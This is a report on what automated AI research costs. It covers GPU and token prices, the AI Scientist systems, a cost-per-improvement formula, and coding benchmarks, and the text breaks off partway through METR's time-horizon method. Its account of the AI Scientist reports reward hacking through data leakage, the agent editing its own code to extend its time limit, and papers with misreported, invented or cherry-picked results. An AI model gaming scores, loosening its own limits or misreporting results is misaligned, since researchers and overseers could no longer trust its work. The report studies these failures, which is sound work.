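# What makes automated AI research practical: the cost of computing and the coding ability of language models

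## What a research agent does and what it costs

An autonomous research agent is a language model with tools that runs machine learning experiments with little human help. It proposes a change to the code that trains another model, makes the edit, starts the training run, reads the score and picks what to try next. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing cost, because the cost comes from repeating the whole loop many times.

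Machine learning is a natural place to try automated research because its experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Whether this is practical depends mainly on whether experiments and model calls are cheap enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times, and whether the model's code edits work often enough to justify the repetition.

### The research cycle

A research agent follows much the same loop as a human researcher. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), a paper on making research agents cheaper, breaks the loop into five steps: propose a hypothesis, change the code, run the experiment, analyze the result, and decide what to try next. Suppose a researcher is training a small language model and suspects that it would learn faster with larger updates to its weights early in training. She edits two lines of the training script, trains the model for ten minutes and checks the loss,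 which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the loss is lower than her previous best, she keeps the edit. Otherwise she undoes it and tries something else.

A language model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it open files and run commands, keeps a record of earlier attempts, and sets its instructions and budget. A scaffold can be very small. *Remember, Don't Re-read* builds on *autoresearch*, a scaffold by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has three files. One prepares the data and is off limits to the agent, another holds the training script, which the agent may rewrite, and the third gives research directions in ordinary English. The agent's only feedback is the target score.

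The same loop can also run for months. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked for about ten weeks on a shared computing cluster and submitted roughly 150 jobs. It saved one version of the code for each hypothesis it accepted, and it reverted the other changes but kept a log of them. The jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours in total, or about 16 each on average. A GPU-hour, the usual unit for renting AI computing, is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training.

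### What each step uses

The training run uses experiment compute, the processors that run what the agent proposes. The agent uses its own model to propose changes, edit code and read results, and running that model incurs the inference cost. Developers usually calculate this cost by counting tokens (fragments of words) and applying the public price of the model's API, the interface through which companies sell access. People write the starting code, choose the score, and check whether an apparent gain is real. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that tokens, experiment compute and human labor make it difficult to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

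Training typically takes over 90% of the elapsed time but needs no model calls, according to *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026). An agent that called its model every few minutes to check on training would spend more than $50 a day on those checks. Monitoring the run with ordinary operating-system checks instead reduced the cost of model calls to $0.08 per 24-hour cycle.

How an agent handles memory also affects its cost. In the plain *autoresearch* pattern, the model re-reads the full history of results at every step, so each step costs more than the last and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of experiments. *Remember, Don't Re-read* proposes a scaffold that carries its state forward, which keeps the cost of each step flat.

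There doesn't seem to be a typical ratio between the cost of an agent's inference and the cost of its experiments. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), where the experiments were short game simulations, the research agent was the main expense. It used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per round, while the models inside an evaluation used 5,000 to 10,000. A full pass through the tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, can cost over $300 in API credits and about $360 for time on an A100, an older data-center GPU. With larger training runs, experiments would make up more of the cost.

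### The AI Scientist of 2024

The AI Scientist was the first system to carry out the whole research cycle at a low reported price. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced it in August 2024 with partners at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Earlier automation in machine learning had mostly searched for better settings or network designs within a range that people had defined by hand. The AI Scientist could edit the code itself and wrote up the results as a paper.

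In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a person supplied a template, a small working program that trained a simple model, often within minutes. One template trained a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The other two covered diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, and "grokking", a sudden late improvement that some networks show in training. The agent's model generated about fifty ideas per run and searched the literature to discard those too close to existing work. For each remaining idea, an open-source coding assistant named Aider planned up to five experiments and edited the template. When an experiment crashed or exceeded its time limit, the scaffold returned the error to Aider, which could try up to four times to fix it. Aider then made the plots and wrote a conference paper section by section, and a separate model call reviewed the result.

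Aider's best success rate on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports and requests from software projects, was 18.9%. Lu and colleagues credited this level of reliability, together with their own additions, with making full automation possible for the first time. Such a low rate could be enough because the job was much easier than SWE-bench. The templates were short, self-contained files, and Aider got several tries and could use the error message to fix its code.

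The headline figure was less than $15 a paper. Lu and colleagues attributed most of the cost to API fees and called the experiments' computing cost negligible. A run of some fifty ideas took about 12 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center GPUs of the time, which is about 96 GPU-hours, or just under two per idea. The total they list for a run with the cheapest model, DeepSeek Coder, is about $10, so the totals apparently cover model fees but not GPU rental. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, rental would add $192 to a run whose model fees were about $250 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the best papers. The actual addition could have been smaller, since the experiments used little of the GPUs' capacity and would probably have run about as fast on cheaper ones.

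Lu and colleagues listed many failures. Aider could not implement a large share of the ideas, and it sometimes implemented an idea wrongly in a way that was hard to notice. Some changes to the language-model template leaked information about upcoming text into the model. This is reward hacking, because it improved the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. One paper reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. When experiments ran too long, the agent sometimes edited the code to extend its own time limit. Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

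Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) got worse results in an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They gave the system a template for a small recommendation algorithm and two seed ideas, and it added ten more. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the agent was supposed to vary a parameter from 2 to 5 but left it at 2. The API bill was $42, or $6 a paper. Not counting installation, the work also took 25 hours of human effort, or about three and a half hours a paper. Writing the template took 15 of those hours.

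The system's successor, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), dropped the templates and Aider. It writes its own starting code and explores a branching tree of variants. The team submitted three of its papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one success in three is weak evidence of the quality of the unfiltered output. An audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) compared the scores in agents' papers with what their code produced and found seven errors in this successor's papers, the most of the four existing systems it examined. Some of the errors were results cherry-picked from the long experiment history that a tree search produces.

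### Cost per accepted improvement

A price per paper, or per experiment, doesn't show what a useful result costs. For an agent that tries to improve a piece of code, the natural unit is a change that survives re-testing and stays in. The acceptance rate is the share of attempted changes that get that far, and it ties the three kinds of cost together:

*cost per accepted improvement = (inference + experiment compute + human checking, per attempt) ÷ acceptance rate*

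The formula follows *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which divides a model's expected cost per attempt at a problem by its probability of answering correctly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or ten at a 10% acceptance rate. If no attempt ever succeeds, the cost is infinite however cheap the attempts are. The term for human time has a precedent in *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models that adds the cost of a reviewer's time to the model's fee. It assumes $50 an hour and 20 seconds per image, or about 28 cents per image. Judging a change to training code takes longer, and $15 would buy 18 minutes at the same wage.

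The figures in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Inference | Experiment compute | Human checking | Acceptance rate | Cost per accepted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 | $4 | $15 | 10% | $200 |
| Compute price halves | $1 | $2 | $15 | 10% | $180 |
| Acceptance rate doubles | $1 | $4 | $15 | 20% | $100 |
| A person checks only changes that pass an automatic test | $1 | $4 | $1.50 | 10% | $65 |
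| The same, and compute price halves | $1 | $2 | $1.50 | 10% | $45 |

When a person checks every attempt, compute is a fifth of the cost, so halving its price saves only 10%. Doubling the acceptance rate halves the total cost of each accepted change, because failed attempts also use tokens and need checking. If an automatic test screens out the failures and a person checks only the one change in ten that passes, compute makes up most of the cost, and halving its price saves almost a third. This requires a score that is hard to game, which the AI Scientist's language-model template did not have.

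The AI Scientist's results show how the acceptance rate affects the cost of an accepted improvement, if a completed paper counts as one. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, each run cost about $250 in model fees for 51 or 52 ideas, or roughly $5 an idea. On the diffusion template, 38 ideas got through their experiments and became papers, at about $6.60 each. On the language-model template, only 20 did, at $12.50 each. An attempt cost the same on both templates, and the difference in cost per paper came almost entirely from how often the code worked. GPT-4o often failed to produce a document that would compile, and its papers cost $19 to $23 each by the same calculation, well above the headline figure.

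The cost per accepted paper also depends heavily on the standard for acceptance. Beel and colleagues got seven papers for $42, but at most three had no wrong numbers. Counting only those, each paper cost at least $14 and took more than eight hours of human work.

The price of compute therefore has to be judged together with coding ability. An edit that crashes immediately wastes some tokens and a few seconds of processor time, while one with a bug that raises no error wastes a full training run and then an afternoon of someone's time. At a 10% acceptance rate, every dollar spent per attempt adds $10 to the cost of an improvement; at 50%, it adds $2. Expensive experiments therefore need a model that codes well. For the same reason, a more expensive model can be cheaper overall. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with a human expert as the fallback, Erol and colleagues put the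 expected cost of a correct answer at $14.67 with the lightweight GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model that costs more per token.

The formula counts improvements without weighing them by size, so ten trivial gains look better than one large one. It also gives an average, and *The Retry Tax* (2026) points out that the average cost of the tasks completed so far can differ from the cost of completing one more, because the mix of unsolved tasks changes. The same is probably true for an agent that has already found the easy gains in a training script. The human term is also hard to estimate when the material needed to check a run is missing. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

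### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers every term in the formula.

- Market prices for rented processors and model use show what each input costs, though not how much of it an agent will need.
- Coding tests show how often a model's edits pass a check, on tasks that somebody has already specified.
- Case reports of agents running small experiments come closest to a measured acceptance rate, with the drawback that people tend to publish the runs that went well.
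- Controlled comparisons give people and agents the same problem and the same score, and can show at what budget one overtakes the other.
- Experiments that vary an agent's compute budget show whether extra spending buys better results or just more attempts.
- Trials of open-ended research, where the agent must choose its own question, method and measure, test the judgment that a fixed score makes unnecessary.
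- Records from AI companies cover the largest and most recent use of agents, but the companies choose what to release.
- Economic models work out how much faster research could go if labor became cheap and computing stayed scarce, and their answers depend on how easily one can replace the other.
- Forecasts show what informed people expect of costs and abilities, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened.

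## Prices of rented processors and of model use

A five-minute experiment on an H100 cost about 33 cents at the prices companies posted in early November 2026. Renting an H100 got cheaper from 2023 until the autumn of 2025, then more expensive through most of 2026. The price of using a model with any fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, but agents now use so many tokens that running them can cost nearly as much as a salary.

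### How cloud experimentation works

A researcher can rent a single data-center GPU for an hour. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* lists a one-hour minimum, about 90 seconds of setup and no contract. Other companies rent GPUs by the second, which suits an agent better because a training run may last only a few minutes and the agent needs no GPU while it decides what to try next.

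Modal, a cloud company, sells GPU time in containers. A container packages a program with the software it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. The agent writes a script, including a line specifying the number and type of GPUs, and launches the script. The container starts within seconds, and the rental ends when the work is done.

Renting forty GPUs for one hour costs the same as renting one GPU for forty hours, so an agent can run many short experiments at once at no extra cost. Modal demonstrated this by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an OpenAI contest problem that asks for the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. In 15 hours the agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours. After four small test runs, it started about 40 single-GPU runs at once, each with different settings, and had all the results in 36 minutes. It later tested its five best configurations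 on eight GPUs each. When it had a bug to fix, it went back to running one or two experiments at a time. Reserving a cluster of 40 GPUs for the same 15 hours would have meant paying for 600 GPU-hours, with the GPUs idle 60% of the time. Modal picked the example to sell its service, but the same calculation applies to any workload that rises and falls this much.

Because of a bug, the last step, compressing the finished model, ran on an ordinary processor and took more than 45 minutes. The agent kept raising the time limit, eventually to two hours, but every run timed out. It used more than 60 GPU-hours, a quarter of the total, before it rewrote the step to run on a GPU.

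Agents also need a sandbox, a container cut off from the rest of the system, because they often run code that no person has read. A faulty command can then damage only what is inside the container. A sandbox also lets people set spending and time limits from outside. Such a limit would have stopped the AI Scientist from giving itself more time, provided it had no permission to change that limit too.

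Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount if the customer accepts that they may take it back at short notice. For this interruptible or "spot" capacity, Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a typical discount of 46% on GPUs of the H100's generation. The discount doesn't include the cost of redoing lost work, which depends mainly on how long the run is. Suppose interruptions come at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and an interrupted run has to start again from the beginning. A run that needs *T* hours then takes, on average,

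*expected hours = (e^(λT) − 1) ÷ λ*

At an illustrative rate of one interruption every ten hours, a five-minute run takes only 0.4% longer on average. A 24-hour run that has to start over after each interruption takes about 100 hours on average, so it costs more than twice the on-demand price even with the discount. Saving its state every hour cuts the average to about 25 hours, plus the time for saving and restarting, and preserves most of the discount. Spot capacity therefore suits an agent that runs many short experiments.

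### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

The longest public series of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a weighted average of market prices and the usual price ranges for on-demand rental and one-year contracts, all in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
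| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

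Prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026. The composite index fell 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, while rental companies had plenty of GPUs and competed for customers. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose almost 40%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Most observers had expected H100 prices to keep falling as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, came into use.

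SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Demand came from image and video generation, from companies running open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), and above all from agents that work through many steps and use tokens continuously. On the supply side, memory chips became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Coding agents, which make automated research possible, have therefore also helped make the processors needed for its experiments more expensive.

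The composite index barely moved during this squeeze. On-demand providers usually keep a set price for months, so when demand rises they run out of stock first. Posted prices went up later. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found H100 list prices rising at several providers by October. A Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, that show the H100 rising from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, apparently because firms that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. In Sarı's index for the research firm AIMultiple, the median on-demand price rose from $3.38 in August, as Akash Network (2026) reports, to $3.92 in early November. These indexes sample different sellers, so their price levels differ from those in the table above, but the direction is the same.

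Rental prices for the H100's successors rose faster. On Ornn's index, the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz. 정 puts it at $6.75 in September. AIMultiple's median price rose from $6.22 in August to $7.99 in November for the B200, and from $7.98 to $9.32 for the newer B300. The price of the H200, an H100 with more memory, rose only from $4.47 to $4.61.

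At the end of November there were signs that rental prices were starting to fall. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its hourly rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. Sarı's price data end on November 2, too early to show this. SpaceX's new rent is still well above the November median for a B200, so the cut may reflect an unusually high starting price more than a change in the wider market. It's too soon to tell whether the increase of 2026 is over, and Akash Network, which has an interest in the rental market, suggested that prices for newer hardware could rise another 10% to 20% in 2027.

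### Price per hour and price per computation

A newer GPU costs more per hour but also does more arithmetic in that time. The table divides Sarı's November median prices by each chip's peak speed, as listed in Nvidia's specifications, at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The last column shows what it costs on each chip to do as much arithmetic as an H100 can do in an hour.

| GPU | Price per hour | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Price of one H100-hour of arithmetic |
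|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | 0.32 | about $6.10 |
| H100 | $3.92 | 1 | about $3.90 |
| H200 | $4.61 | 1 | about $4.60 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2.28 | about $3.50 |

An A100 costs half as much per hour as an H100 but over 50% more for the same arithmetic. The B200 has the highest hourly price of the four and the lowest price per computation, though this advantage is small. Even on a B200, the arithmetic an H100 does in an hour cost more in November 2026 than the price of about $2.80 that SemiAnalysis' index gave for an hour on an actual H100 a year earlier. The two indexes differ in method, but computing itself probably got more expensive over that year, not just the use of a particular chip.

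Few programs reach peak speed, and small experiments run far below it. A tiny model can leave most of a B200 idle while the renter pays for the whole processor. The hourly price then matters more than peak speed, and a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090, at a median of $0.48 an hour, may be the best choice. The H200's extra memory can also make it faster than an H100 on jobs that depend on moving data, but the table does not reflect this.

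### The price of model use

Companies that sell access to models usually charge per million tokens, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, $15 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Each of these models was better than the one before, so the price of a given level of ability fell faster than the list prices did.

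The research institute Epoch AI tracked the price of model use by fixing a score on a test and finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date. In 2025 it estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so they may not last. A cheap model can match an older one on a test and still be worse at editing an unfamiliar training script.

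Open-weight models are one way to pay less. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. At a given level on a general index of ability, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one. Running such a model on rented GPUs cut the cost to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the GPUs were always busy. A single research agent can't keep them busy, because it spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish. If the GPUs generated text only 5% of the time, each token would cost 20 times as much, or $2.40 to $7.00 per million. Renting GPUs to run a model therefore makes sense mainly for someone with many agents to share them.

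Falling token prices don't necessarily reduce the bill, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used. If the price falls to a tenth and an agent uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Agents use a lot of tokens because they re-read so much at each step and often run as several copies at once. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, used billions of tokens in a single week in early 2026 and paid about $5 per million on average, or at least $10,000 for the week. Many users pay less than the list price at first, since a subscription includes an allowance. An agent working day and night will soon use up that allowance, and Ornn treats the list price as the cost of any further use.

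*Nature*'s news pages reported in 2026 on AI bills as large as a postdoc's salary. As a rough calculation, a bill of $65,000 a year at $5 per million tokens covers 13 billion tokens, or about 36 million a day. The agent in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* used up to 100,000 tokens per round, so 36 million tokens would be enough for about 360 rounds at that maximum. One agent running five-minute experiments around the clock could complete at most 288 rounds a day, so two agents could use all 36 million tokens.

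Nvidia's staff describe even higher spending. Tom's Hardware quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that in his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said he would be alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Both work for the company that sells the processors. Catanzaro's remark is better evidence of actual spending, since Huang was talking about what people should spend, but Catanzaro's team works on deep learning and probably uses far more computing than most.

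### From a five-minute run to a frontier model

Three list prices from the autumn of 2026 give a range for what experiments cost. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an H100 from Massed Compute at $2.73 an hour, Sarı gives a median of $3.92, and IntuitionLabs gives Amazon's on-demand price as $6.88.

| Job | GPU-hours | At $2.73 | At $3.92 | At $6.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
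| Five minutes on one H100 | 0.083 | $0.23 | $0.33 | $0.57 |
| A day on eight H100s | 192 | $524 | $753 | $1,321 |
| A project of 3,000 GPU-hours | 3,000 | $8,190 | $11,760 | $20,640 |

Storage and data transfer cost extra. Billing rules affect the smallest job most. With a one-hour minimum charge, a single five-minute run costs the full $2.73, but the agent can split that charge across up to a dozen runs in the same hour. Amazon's price is for a server with eight H100s, so a five-minute run that uses only one of them costs $4.59.

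The 3,000 GPU-hour project is close to a real case. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks, which would cost about $9,400 at the median H100 price. That is a lot for a student, but less than a company would pay an engineer for the same ten weeks.

In a five-minute experiment, the agent's own model can cost more than the training run. At $5 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens cost 50 cents, as much as about eight minutes on an H100. That is negligible in a day-long run on eight GPUs, so the length of the run affects which model to use. Suppose a cheaper model does the agent's work for 10 cents instead of 50. With five-minute runs, an attempt then costs 43 cents instead of 83. Leaving out the cost of human checking, the cheaper model is worth using as long as its acceptance rate is more than about half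 the better model's. With day-long runs, it saves 40 cents out of $753, and almost any drop in the acceptance rate makes it the more expensive choice.

Training a frontier model costs far more. Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours to train. At the November 2026 median this would cost about $121 million, as much as ten thousand projects of 3,000 GPU-hours. Frontier models have become more expensive since 2024. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls developing a cutting-edge model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition" and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. This includes all development costs, not just the final training run. Even so, $2 billion would pay for about 170,000 of the 3,000-hour projects. A graduate student with an agent can afford to test ideas on small models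 all year, but cannot afford to test any of them at frontier scale.

### Limits of price data

List prices are a poor guide to costs inside AI companies. These companies own chips or rent them for four or five years, often in clusters of tens of thousands, at privately negotiated prices. They also pay less than the public API price to run their own models, since that price normally includes a profit. But a company short of processors has to take them from paying customers or from its next model to run an agent's experiments. Its real cost is then what that other work would have earned, and price indexes don't measure this.

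Listed GPUs are also not always available to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, although some of the others may have been available, as many sellers don't publish their stock. The shortage matters a great deal for anyone who needs dozens of linked GPUs for a week, but probably matters little for an agent that needs one GPU for five minutes.

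The low price of a small experiment doesn't measure how much one learns from it. In Modal's demonstration, the agent's 68 exploratory runs took 14 GPU-hours, 6% of the total, and reduced the model's prediction error from 1.42 to 1.34 bits per byte. Running the best configurations on eight GPUs instead of one reduced it to 1.14, mostly because of the additional computing. At that stage the agent ran only its five best configurations at full size, so the cheap runs may have ruled out a setting that would have done better there. Finding out would have meant paying for full-size runs of the rejected settings.

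## Tests of how well models write and edit code

The best models of late 2026 almost always succeed at short, well-specified changes to code. They do much worse on large changes to unfamiliar programs, and the top score on some recent tests is still below 50%. An agent that works on one small training script mostly makes short changes, so its coding is probably already good enough for that job.

Coding tests measure only part of the acceptance rate, because an edit can work exactly as intended and still not improve the score:

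*acceptance rate = share of edits that work × share of working edits that help*

If half of an agent's edits work and one in ten of those helps, the acceptance rate is 5%. Perfect coding would double it to 10%, and only better ideas could raise it further.

### Why editing is harder than writing

A model writing a new program only has to satisfy the request, but a model editing an existing program also has to fit in with other people's earlier decisions, many of them undocumented.

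Finding the right place to edit is often the hardest part of changing code. Suppose an agent has to halve the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates to a model's weights. The rate may appear in both a settings file and the training script, and a third file may multiply it by the number of GPUs. If the agent edits a value that another file overrides, the run finishes normally with the old learning rate, and the agent wrongly concludes that halving it made no difference. Beel and colleagues saw a similar failure when the AI Scientist was supposed to vary a parameter but left it at 2.

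The model then has to write the change in a format that the scaffold can apply. If the model misquotes the line it is replacing, even by a few spaces, the scaffold may not find the line.

An edit can also break other parts of the program. Many parts may use the same function, so a change that suits one can make another fail. In machine learning the damage is sometimes invisible. For example, a change to how a script loads its training data may also alter the test data, so the new score can't be compared with the old ones.

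When a program crashes, the error message gives the line where the program stopped, which may not be the line with the mistake. For example, an agent that widens one layer of a network may get an error from the next layer, which still expects the old width. To repair the edit, the agent has to trace the crash back to its cause.

### Edit formats

A model can return an edit in three common ways. It can send back the whole file with the change made. It can quote the old lines and give the new ones, and the scaffold then finds the old lines and replaces them. Or it can write a diff, the format programmers use to exchange changes, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. A standard diff also gives line numbers.

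Having a model return a short edit instead of the whole file reduces cost. For example, a 600-line script might be about 6,000 tokens long, and a search-and-replace edit to a few of its lines about 200. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the whole file costs 30 cents and the edit costs one cent. An agent that runs 288 five-minute experiments a day would spend about $86 on whole files or about $3 on short edits.

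Early models often couldn't use the cheaper formats. In 2023, the developer of Aider, the coding assistant inside the first AI Scientist, compared formats on small Python exercises. *GPT code editing benchmarks* reports that returning the whole file was the most reliable method for every version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested. This method cost more and limited how large a file the model could edit.

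GPT-4 Turbo had a different problem. It was "lazy", meaning it tended to leave a placeholder comment where it should have written code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that asking for diffs cut this to about a third. GPT models were very bad at line numbers, so Aider told them to leave the numbers out and treated each piece of the diff as a search and replace.

The Claude 3 models of early 2024 still differed in which editing formats they could handle. In Aider's tests, Claude 3 Opus worked best with search-and-replace edits, while the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet was reliable only with whole files. Sonnet solved 43.6% of the exercises on its first try and 54.9% after a second.

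By the end of 2024 the problem had mostly disappeared, at least on short files. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* shows OpenAI's o1 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first, each solving 84.2% of 133 exercises. Both used the correct edit format in all but one exercise (99.2%). Aider then replaced the exercises with harder ones in several programming languages.

### SWE-bench

Aider's exercises are small and self-contained. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses real changes to 12 public Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a user's bug report or request, with the change a developer later made to resolve it. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch.

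OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passes on the original code and is run again to confirm that the patch didn't break anything those tests cover. A patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

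Some of the original tasks were unfair, for example because the issue was too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this version rose from about 64% in April 2025 to 75% in August, according to comments in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Progress then slowed, and the record in February 2026 was 80.9%.

OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, usually tests that a correct patch could fail. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. In another, the developer's original change had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

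That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the test. A model that had not seen the tasks in training would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models were close to that score. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked had seen at least some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to release notes published after the fix. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one task's description and solution from the task's ID alone.

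OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It may have had a competitive reason, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a record 80.9%. But Epoch AI, which runs the test itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The tests that replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized the answers. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on Pro and concludes that half of its apparent skill was leakage. The scores don't justify that conclusion, because Pro and Verified contain different tasks and some of the gap could be due to Pro's tasks being harder.

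Newer tests also raise the standard for passing. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, could merge a model's patch, based on criteria that experienced maintainers wrote. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other patch earns partial credit, so a score of 45% doesn't mean the model solved 45% of the tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger.

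| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

These six models scored within eight points of each other on version 1.1 but almost 22 points apart on version 2.0. Models that score similarly on moderate tasks can therefore differ a lot on harder ones. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in showing that coding is, in its words, "far from solved", but that interest does not as easily explain the spread between other companies' models.

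Other rankings from the autumn of 2026 also put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led an index of coding agents with 70 points, followed by a group at about 67 that included GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the same two models scored 167 and 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index. The best model overall isn't always the best at code. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional fields but found it weak at software engineering.

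For a research agent, cost per task may matter more than a three-point lead in score. GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used only a third as many, so each task cost about the same.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score on a coding test is a poor guide to how big a job a model can handle. METR therefore converts test results into the time a person would need to do the jobs the model can handle. It introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

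METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. A model then tries every task six times. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, and METR rescores runs where they find it.

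Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve follows from a formula that METR published in March 2026:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

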